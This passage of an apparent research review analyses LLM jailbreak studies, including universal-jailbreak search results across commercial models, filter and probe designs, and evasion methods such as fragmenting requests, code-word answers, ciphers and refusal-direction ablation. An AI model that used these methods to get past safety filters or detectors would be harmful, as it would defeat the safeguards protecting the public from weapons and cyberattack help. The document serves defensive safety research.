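*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to sort jailbreaks by cause instead. It uses two categories from Wei and colleagues, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and adds lack of robustness and a fourth category for attacks that mix at least two of the others. The categories come from an analysis of published attacks. To confirm them, researchers would have to repair one weakness in a model and check that the attacks in that category stop working while the rest still work. The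 mixed category is also a problem, because most of the jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues tested combine several techniques and could easily end up in it.

The MLCommons results show how much the same techniques can vary in effect. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first as they were and then rewritten with eleven attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, or by 7.57 percentage points. For the three models with at most 31 billion parameters, the average rise was about 21 points. If all eight models count equally, the average change for the five larger ones must have been

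(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 ≈ −0.5 points

Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised the jailbreak and refused because of it, or failed to understand the rewritten request. They also suggest that the automated judges, which tended to label safe answers as unsafe, may have made mistakes.

Averaged over all eight models, role-play and template jailbreaks were among the most successful, as were those that put the request in a structured format. Maple and colleagues publish each category's success rate only as this average, partly to avoid helping attackers, so their results can't show whether the same mechanisms worked on each model.

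### FAR.AI's test of combined techniques

Timm and colleagues tested the models that were four companies' flagships in July 2026: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They used the companies' commercial APIs, with the companies' own safeguards running. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

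They drew 1,000 combinations of primitives at random. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, then built another 500 from the same list. Both sets were spread about evenly over the 23 primitives that can carry a request. None of the jailbreaks changed in response to a model's answers.

To save money, the researchers tested each combination in three stages. A combination first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. Those that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination that worked on at least 54 of them (75%) counted as a universal jailbreak, even if it did so in only one domain.

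| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none.

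These counts are probably too low for Grok and Gemini, because the automated judges were strict. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, they missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates applied equally to every jailbreak, one with a true success rate of t would have an expected measured rate of

0.764t + 0.023(1 − t)

For this to reach 75%, t would have to be about 98%. In biology, the judges missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67% on average. That may be one reason random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. It can't be the only reason, because ten of the expert combinations passed in biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3.

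The judges' strictness is unlikely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. The researchers checked 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by hand and found no successful jailbreaks after reviewing the disputed cases.

The expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they produced about as many on the newer model, or more. If Grok 4.5 had a general defence against these techniques, it should have resisted them in those domains too. The company may have trained the model on more biology requests or added a filter for them, but the test results aren't enough to determine which.

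### Did the expert find different weaknesses?

The expert's combinations worked far more often than random ones, either because they exploited the same weak points more effectively or because they reached new ones. To find out, Timm and colleagues calculated the average success rate of each set for both vulnerable models in all five domains. This gave ten pairs of numbers, which they compared by rank correlation:

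1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is 10, and d is the difference between a pair's rank in the random results and its rank in the expert results. The correlation was 0.93, which means the squared differences add up to about 12. For example, four of the ten pairs could be one place apart in the two rankings, two could be two places apart and four could match exactly. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited weak points that random search had already exposed.

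The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Grok was more vulnerable than Gemini overall, which alone could produce much of the agreement. If every Grok domain ranked above every Gemini domain in both sets, and the order within each model were random, the correlation would still average about 0.76. Both sets also used the same 67 primitives. Finally, the comparison is by domain, so two jailbreaks that both work on chemistry requests would count as agreeing even if they worked for different reasons.

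The results for single techniques are more informative. The researchers measured each technique's effect as the difference in success rate between random combinations that included it and those that didn't. The five techniques that the expert favoured most relative to random search all raised the success rate. Five that the expert left out made little difference or lowered it.

Timm and colleagues also highlight three techniques that consistently raised jailbreak success across domains on both Grok and Gemini, and three whose effect varied by model and domain. Because the two models come from different companies, the first three are evidence that they share some weak points. But the six techniques are examples chosen from 67, so they don't show how common each pattern is. The public report omits details of the successful jailbreaks, so it is hard to judge whether the three consistent techniques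 also share a cause.

Grok's 385 universal jailbreaks also don't amount to 385 separate weaknesses, since many contain the same primitives. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of primitives they share divided by the number that appear in either, after setting aside any that appear in all of them. Two jailbreaks with four primitives each, three of them shared, have an overlap of 3/5, or 0.6. The researchers use this measure to discount near-duplicates when they estimate costs. In a simplified version of their formula, n equally effective jailbreaks with an average overlap of o count as

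n / [1 + (n − 1)o]

distinct ones. With an overlap of 0.1, Grok's 385 expert jailbreaks would count as about 10 and its 63 random ones as about 9. With an overlap of 0.5, both sets would count as about 2. The number of successes can therefore grow a great deal without much change in the number of different ways in.

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the project, Grok's cheapest domain was cyberattacks, at $24 per universal jailbreak. The more elaborate estimate allows for near-duplicates, jailbreaks that only just pass and the cost of confirming that one works. It raises the figure for cyberattacks to $206, the highest of the four domains in which Grok had any universal jailbreaks. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been near-duplicates or only narrowly successful.

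### One template on 23 models

In a test published in September 2026, an independent researcher used the same jailbreak template on 23 models from seven providers, not including OpenAI. All the techniques in the template had appeared in earlier work. The researcher inserted 179 harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks into it and had a language model score the answers with StrongREJECT's criteria. Only a perfect score counted as a success. The researcher tested most models twice, once with reasoning off or at its lowest setting and once with it set high.

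| Model | Success with little or no reasoning | Success with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |

One fixed prompt worked almost every time on models from several companies. This is stronger evidence of a shared weakness than success with a technique that the attacker adapts to each target. But the prompt never worked on the three newer Claude models, although it worked on every request with an older one.

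FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this template succeeded only once on Grok and dozens of times on Gemini. The researcher had found Grok 4 easy to jailbreak in late 2025 and thinks its developer may since have blocked this prompt, though nobody has confirmed this. If so, the fix evidently did little to stop other combinations of public techniques.

Even on one model, success depended heavily on the subject of the request. Without reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful answers to 26 of 29 cyber requests but only 35 of the other 150. By FAR.AI's 75% standard, the template would count as universal on this model only for cyberattacks.

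The template sometimes made a model safer. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the requests without the template, mostly after describing the information as public knowledge, and none with it. Three large models in the MLCommons test also gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. A familiar jailbreak may serve as a warning sign. Kimi K3 described the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of the reasoning it wrote in response to the template.

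### The parts that matter differ between models

To see what made the template work, the researcher removed each of its six parts in turn and ran it again on some of the models without reasoning. One part was useless on all of them. Each of the other five was important for at least one model, but not always the same one. Removing the part that mattered most on average cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave harmful answers to 47% of requests without it.

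Different effects don't necessarily mean different causes, because models may vary in how much it takes to stop them refusing. Suppose three parts of a prompt weaken refusal by 4, 3 and 3 units in every model. A model that complies once refusal is weakened by 9 units will refuse if any one part is removed, while a model that needs only 5 units will still comply. Each part would seem essential for the first model and useless for the second, even though it weakens refusal equally in both.

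This can't explain everything, because the parts' order of importance would then be the same for all models, apart from ties, and it varied. Even Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, from the same company and generation, depended on different parts. The template therefore seems to have worked partly for different reasons on different models. However, removing a part also shortens the prompt, and the researcher did not fully separate the two effects.

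Chang and colleagues also found that the best template for one model was seldom the best for another, even when the models differed only in their pretraining run. Some of the variation between commercial models could therefore be due to chance rather than their developers' decisions. Either way, combining techniques would help an attacker, because a prompt that uses several techniques can work on models that are each vulnerable to only one or two of them.

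### Training or filters?

Jailbreak success rates on commercial products measure the combined effect of training and filters. Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5, so FAR.AI's result for that model is weak evidence of how well the model would refuse without them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With safeguards running, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks in the first tests and on none after further changes.

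An outsider testing the finished product would see only the 0%. Most of the protection against this jailbreak came from blocking, not from the model's refusals. But the test doesn't show that the jailbreak defeated the model's training, because the model completed just as many of these tasks without the jailbreak.

In the 23-model test, the researcher counted how often a model's interface returned no text at all, which usually suggests that a filter blocked the answer. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 returned nothing for 64% of the jailbreak prompts with reasoning off and for all of them with it on. Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model tested without a filter, gave harmful answers 99.4% of the time. Filters probably account for much of that difference, but the models also differ in age and training.

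Grok's filters, by contrast, blocked 30% to 41% of the plain requests, depending on the model, but none of the requests in the template. Most of the template's failures on Grok 4.5 must therefore have come later, from the model's refusals or from a safeguard that returns a message instead of an empty response.

The template never worked on any of the three models. Claude Opus and Sonnet returned nothing for about half of the requests, while Claude Haiku 4.5 always returned some text. Haiku's training may therefore have been enough to stop the template, although a filter could also have produced its refusals.

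Kimi K3 provides better evidence about training. With high reasoning, the jailbreak success rate fell from 20.1% to 0%, and the model's reasoning usually identified the jailbreak, so at least some of the resistance came from the model itself. The open models in the MLCommons test also responded very differently to the same attacks. Filters therefore can't be the only reason that a technique works on one model and fails on another.

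### When a search finds nothing

FAR.AI's zeros are less reassuring than they look. If a share p of all valid combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This probability is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the result is compatible with nearly 0.3% of combinations working, which would be almost 300,000 universal jailbreaks out of 100 million combinations. The expert's 500 failures make such a high number less likely, but it is harder to calculate an upper limit from them because the expert didn't choose combinations at random.

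Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which they say take more resources but are particularly effective against well-protected models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used such attacks. The two models resisted most attempts, and fixed methods of disguising a request almost always failed. Most of the successful attacks kept adjusting the prompt. They succeeded on individual requests and may not generalise into a universal jailbreak.

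The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, has found universal jailbreaks where FAR.AI found none. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's experts developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

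OpenAI published that account on 9 July 2026, a few days before FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The fixes may have made the model harder to jailbreak by then, but it was still vulnerable. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote on 3 August that a recent universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They also mention an alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, limited to a narrow range of cyber requests, that led the US government to shut down access to the model within days of its launch.

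The institute's success is compatible with FAR.AI's failure because the institute had far more access. Its testers could read the reasoning and exact rules of the system that monitored GPT-5.6, and could immediately see how its classifiers had labelled each attempt. FAR.AI sent fixed prompts through the ordinary interface. An attacker without special access would probably need more time than the institute did, but could keep revising their prompts, which FAR.AI did not do.

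The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although finding them took increasing amounts of expert time for some models and kinds of request. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, compared two models released six months apart. The older one took about 10 minutes to jailbreak with an already public attack, and the newer one took more than 7 hours.

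Davies attributes such improvements mainly to companies' work on safeguards, not to models becoming more capable. In data from a jailbreaking competition, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Results from a single model also fit this explanation. The institute needed about 5 hours to jailbreak it for a narrow set of biological requests that the developer had worked to block, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The model's general ability was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the developer protected each subject or from the requests themselves.

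## Do filters fail for the same reasons as models?

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, blocking by filters provided most of the protection against one universal jailbreak. Filters add protection only if they stop prompts that the model would answer. If a filter had the same weaknesses as the model behind it, a jailbreak that defeated one would usually defeat the other.

### How Anthropic's filters work

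Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of its filters, which guard mainly against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first, *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers then used a language model without safety training to write requests and answers of both kinds. They translated and reworded these examples, put some into known jailbreaks, and added ordinary requests to teach the filters what to let through.

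They used this data to fine-tune two language models as filters. The input filter reads the whole prompt and decides whether to block it. The output filter reads only the answer. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate is too high. Unlike the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues studied, the output filter keeps checking until the end of the answer.

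Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found one that answered all ten in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a real product. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It did well in automated tests, but the red-teamers had not attacked it.

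### Fragments without context

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers later got past this design. Some attackers scattered pieces of a request through a long, innocent text, and the input filter missed the request. Others had the model answer in disguised terms that made sense only alongside the prompt. In the "purple" experiment, for example, a user could tell the model to write "Tuesday" instead of the colour. The answer "red and blue make Tuesday" would look harmless to a filter that checked it without the prompt.

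The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, a single filter that reads the answer together with the prompt. They then reduced the compute it needed, first by having a small filter choose which exchanges a larger one should check, and later by replacing the small filter with a probe. Red-teamers searched each design for serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

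| Design | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 0.073% | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small filter, then larger filter | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

The rate of discovery fell by half with the exchange classifier, but the counts are small. If the first two designs were equally vulnerable, chance alone would give the second two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to check answers than the old output filter did, so context may not explain the whole improvement. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. The paper mentions that experts outside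 the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The probe takes little compute because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. It multiplies them by learned weights, adds up the results and averages the scores of nearby tokens, so that one odd token doesn't stop an answer. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion parameters. In the final design, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to the larger filter, and the system combines the two scores.

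### Causes that filters share with models

A filter learns from examples, so it can have gaps in coverage, as safety training can. Wei and colleagues call this problem mismatched generalisation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

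Some of the drops that Young reports reflect the mix of prompts rather than gaps in the filters, because about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A filter that lets nearly everything through will therefore score worse on the new set even if it detects harm equally well in both. The accuracy of Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught an estimated 22% of the harmful public prompts and 20% of the harmful new ones, based on its accuracy on harmless prompts. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives a fall from about 91% to 30%, so it did get worse at detecting harm. It may have been trained on some of the public prompts, or it may depend on explicit wording that the new prompts lack.

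Sharma and colleagues found that filters trained on more examples, and on more ways of altering those examples, generally caught more jailbreaks of kinds not included in their training.

Filters can also have conflicting goals. Two of the filters in Young's tests, from NVIDIA and IBM, sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it. An automated check found such replies in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, respectively. Young suggests that their training as general assistants overrode the newer classification task. This resembles the competition between objectives in chat models, although nobody has tested the explanation by changing the training.

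Within a single conversation, only filters have the problem of judging a fragment without its context. The model reads the whole conversation, so it has the information it needs to recognise a disguised answer, even if it fails to refuse. If an attacker spreads a task over separate conversations, the model lacks the context too.

### A filter that can read less than its model

Developers usually want a filter to be much cheaper than the model it guards, so it is often less capable. An attacker can then write in a form, such as a cipher, that the model can read but the filter can't. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The researchers chose them to cover a range of techniques, so the count doesn't show how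 common ciphers are among real attacks.

Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. This gap matters because Anthropic built the larger filter in its 2026 design from Haiku 4.5. Stronger models also lose less of their ability when responding to jailbreaks. On average, the jailbreaks in the collection lowered science test scores by about 33% for Haiku 4.5 and about 8% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting.

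However, a filter can block a message without decoding it. Sharma and colleagues trained their input filter to stop attempts to set up a code, and most of the jailbreaks in Zhu and colleagues' collection rarely got past Anthropic's deployed filter. Some complex ciphers evaded it on 52% to 92% of 25 harmful biology prompts, but they also reduced the model's ability by about a third. These evasion rates count every exchange the filter let through, which could include some where the model gave no useful help.

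Evidence is mixed on whether larger filters work better. Sharma and colleagues found that larger filters were consistently more robust when the training data stayed the same. In Young's tests, however, Google's 2-billion-parameter filter caught 44.9% of harmful prompts, while its 9-billion-parameter version caught 32.2%. The larger filter also flagged slightly fewer harmless prompts, so part of the difference may come from the filters' thresholds for flagging a prompt.

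### Why no filter can catch everything

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, turn the gap in ability into a mathematical argument. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for the remainder when

r^(2^t)

is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the only known way is to start with r and square it t times, taking the remainder after each step. Someone who knows that n = p × q can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

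For example, let p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 5, so n = 33. Repeated squaring gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. The shortcut replaces 2⁵ = 32 with its remainder on division by 20, which is 12, and 2¹² also leaves a remainder of 4. If t were 1,000,001, the shortened exponent would still be 12, but someone without the primes would face a million squarings. (With numbers this small, they would soon notice a repeating pattern, but real puzzles use enormous primes.)

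In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The attacker then writes an innocent-looking prompt whose wording encodes both the puzzle and the encrypted request. A model with enough time can recover the puzzle, solve it and carry out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell this prompt from an ordinary one, so it must either let the prompt through or block ordinary prompts too.

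The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the filter can't use the model's internals. It also concerns a model specially built to look for hidden puzzles. Ball, Gluch and colleagues acknowledge that this model is contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

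Real ciphers usually look strange, so a filter may be able to detect them. An output filter may also catch a harmful answer even if the prompt looked innocent. The paper's separate theorem about output filters holds even for filters slower than the model, but only when harm is itself hard to recognise, which it wasn't in the "purple" experiment. The theorem about prompts doesn't cover probes, because probes read the model's activations. The argument therefore rules out a guarantee that external filters will work for every possible model, but it doesn't predict how often a good filter will fail on a real one.

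### Do the same prompts defeat both?

The most useful evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues' automated tests of the chemical-weapons filters. Jailbreaks of types the filters had not been trained on succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time with the filters, so the filters missed fewer than about one in 17 of the jailbreaks that defeated the model. However, most jailbreak techniques were developed against models, and an attacker who knows about a filter can look for one that defeats both.

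The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack needed a separate, much easier jailbreak to overcome the models' own refusals. In the test of 23 models, however, a single template got past both Grok's filters and the refusals of some older Grok models.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured directly whether safeguards fail together. They tested seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, one at a time, and searched for jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests against each. Without a safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. A separate filter with 8 billion parameters cut this to 3%, even though the search took the filter into account. A different kind of attack, which used a language model that rewrote its own prompts, succeeded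 19% of the time against the same filter.

They then calculated, for each pair of safeguards, the correlation between the requests that got through one and those that got through the other. For the 15 pairs without the 8-billion-parameter filter, it ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Much of this correlation arises because some requests are easier to get answered, whatever the safeguard. Even two runs of the attack with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.620. Once the researchers allowed for these differences between requests, the average correlation for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

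This result is less informative than it seems, because five of the six other safeguards hardly reduced the attack's success. A safeguard that blocks nothing lets through whatever the model would answer, so two such safeguards will seem to fail together. The one effective filter had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110 with the others, but it failed so rarely that these are hard to interpret. The search also produced different prompts for each safeguard, so the correlations measure whether two safeguards fail on the same requests, not whether one prompt would defeat both.

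### Detectors that read activations

A probe depends on the same activations as the model's refusals, so a jailbreak might defeat both. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a probe on a middle layer of Vicuna blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the 100 jailbreaks tailored to it. On the better-protected Llama 2, it blocked 49% of them.

Cunningham and colleagues had more success combining a probe with a filter. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the scores of the probe and a separate filter agreed less than those of two separate filters, although all of them were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a filter also stopped more jailbreaks than combining two filters. However, the red-teamers had not written these prompts to defeat this probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would withstand an attack that targets it.

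*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) examined that situation for JBShield, a detector that flags a prompt only if the model's activations contain strong signals of both harmful content and a jailbreak. In earlier tests on Llama 3 8B, JBShield caught every GCG attack, including one modified to evade it.

In Derya and Sunar's search, strings that suppressed only the model's refusal signal rarely evaded the JBShield detector. Only 6 of 98 (6.1%) both evaded it and produced harmful output. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a prompt can weaken refusal while still registering as harmful. When the search also targeted the detector's harmfulness signal, 47 of 88 strings (53.4%) succeeded.

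Strings that targeted only the harmfulness signal succeeded in 47 of 94 cases, as many as strings that targeted both refusal and the detector, although Derya and Sunar conclude that an attacker does best by targeting both. Weakening the harmfulness signal was apparently enough to make the model comply. If so, the detector and the model's refusals depend partly on the same signal, and an attack on one can defeat the other. This is only a tentative sign of a shared cause, because the experiment covers one small model and includes no randomly chosen strings for comparison.

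The researchers also built a detector that checks the refusal direction at three layers and five tokens. The best attack tailored to it succeeded 7% of the time and took about 13 times as many search steps. The new detector was sometimes worse than JBShield on ordinary jailbreaks. It caught 58% of prompts from PAIR, which rewrites requests in natural language, while JBShield caught 77%.

### Do bypasses carry over between filters?

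Direct measurements are scarce. In Young's tests, 291 of the 935 harmful prompts got past at least seven of the ten filters. Some overlap would occur by chance, since several of the filters miss most harmful prompts. But if the filters' mistakes were independent, given each one's overall accuracy, only about 140 prompts would have got past that many, roughly half the number observed.

Shared weaknesses could explain this, but so could prompts that are hard for any filter or have debatable labels. One of Young's examples of a harmful prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many harmless users might want to know.

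*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports that prompts made using Llama 3.1 8B got past filters from Meta and OpenAI about 82% of the time on average. To judge how much of this is transfer, we would need to know how often the same filters pass the original requests. One of the filters was from the LlamaGuard-3 series, and Young found that the 8-billion-parameter version correctly classified only 21.8% of harmful prompts.

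Tests on image filters found the opposite. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) altered safe images to make a filter flag them as unsafe. This worked 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the filter used to make the altered image, but 0.7% to 3.7% on other filters. The paper attributes the difference to the filters' different image encoders, which would fit Gupta and colleagues' explanation of why image jailbreaks rarely transfer between models. But these were false alarms, and harmful images that evade one filter might transfer differently.

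A better test would be to take prompts that bypass one company's filter and try them on another's, using only requests that both filters block when worded plainly.

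## What each answer implies for defence

Developers have to protect their models before researchers agree on why safeguards fail, and each possible cause calls for a different kind of protection. If jailbreaks all end by weakening one internal signal, a developer can train the model to refuse without relying on that signal. If attackers mostly reuse known techniques, a few examples of each technique may be enough to block other attacks that use it. If each model has its own weaknesses, developers need to run new tests on every release. All of these defences have drawbacks, and a common one is that the model refuses harmless requests.

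### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them. This usually means searching for new jailbreak strings at every stage, which takes a lot of computation. Yu and colleagues found that four different attacks all suppress the refusal direction, so they replaced the search with ablation, which removes that direction during training. If every attack weakens the refusal direction, removing it should imitate them all.

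Their method, refusal feature adversarial training, uses 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and slightly more harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Every four training steps, it computes a new refusal direction at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the direction moves as the parameters change. Half of the time, it removes this direction from the activations for harmful requests, in the last three quarters of the layers. It then adjusts the parameters to make the refusal more likely anyway. On average, training tries to minimise

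−½ log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − ½ log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

The second term preserves ordinary refusals, and the third keeps the model useful. The finished model runs normally, with its refusal direction in place.

The table shows attack success rates for each model in its original form, after ordinary refusal training, and after the new method. The last column gives the rates for an attack that ablates the refusal direction.

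| Model and training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written templates | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
| New method | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 41.1% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% |
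| Ordinary refusal training | 13.5% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% |
| New method | 5.8% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B, original | 28.7% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% | 92.8% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 5.1% | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% | 44.2% |
| New method | 5.2% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 18.8% |

The comparison with ordinary refusal training matters most because both methods used the same data. Against human-written templates, ordinary refusal training alone produced most of the improvement on Mistral and all of it on Gemma. Against GCG, it did very little, while the new method at least halved attack success in every model. The training data included no GCG strings, so this supports the idea that different attacks share a final step.

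It is weaker evidence that that step is the refusal direction in particular. Two other methods disturb a model's inputs or activations in whatever way most encourages a harmful answer, without singling out the refusal direction. On Llama, they reduced GCG's success to 11.8% and 9.1%, slightly lower than the new method's 13.3%. The benefit may come from training the model to refuse under almost any internal disturbance.

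The new method takes much less compute than its rivals. It needs 50% more forward passes (runs of the model) than ordinary training and no extra backward passes (calculations of how to change the parameters). One rival, which runs GCG during training, needs 2,566 times as many forward passes and 6 times as many backward passes as ordinary training. The new method also didn't make the models much more cautious. Mistral's compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, the same level as after ordinary refusal training, and compliance hardly changed in the other two models.

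### Attacks that remove more than one direction

*Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein, 2026) later reported less favourable results for refusal feature adversarial training on Llama 3.2 1B. The attack removes one refusal direction, searches the altered model for another, and repeats this for up to 20 directions. The original model's refusals of harmful requests fell clearly below 30% after four directions were removed. In the adversarially trained model, this took nine directions, or twelve with longer training.

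They also tried an attack that optimises the directions against the finished model. Removing one optimised direction left the trained model refusing 60.0% of harmful requests, compared with 53.0% for the original model. Removing 16 widened the gap to 75.8% against 26.8%. The training therefore made refusal harder to remove, but an attacker with a copy of the model can easily remove many directions.

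Refusals of harmless requests also rose from 7.8% to 23.8%, a larger increase than Yu and colleagues had found. Merchan and colleagues used a smaller model, different data and a training setup that changed every parameter, any of which could explain the difference. In a separate comparison, they trained the model to imitate its original outputs. That brought refusals of harmless requests down to 1.6%, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 45.9% to 42.2%.

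Another defence in the same paper helped against the standard attack but not against one that could use every layer. It trains the model to make its average activations for harmful and harmless requests more alike, so that subtracting one from the other reveals less. Under the standard attack, which ignores directions from the last fifth of the layers, the attacker had to remove 11 directions instead of four. When the attack could use every layer, it had to remove only three, while the original model never fell clearly below 30% even after 20 were removed. The training had apparently moved much of the refusal signal to the layers that the standard attack skips.

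Training can even make the signal easier to find. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that one of the methods that disturb activations concentrated refusal in fewer dimensions. The trained model was slightly better at resisting attacks using refusal directions from other models, but more vulnerable to attacks using its own.

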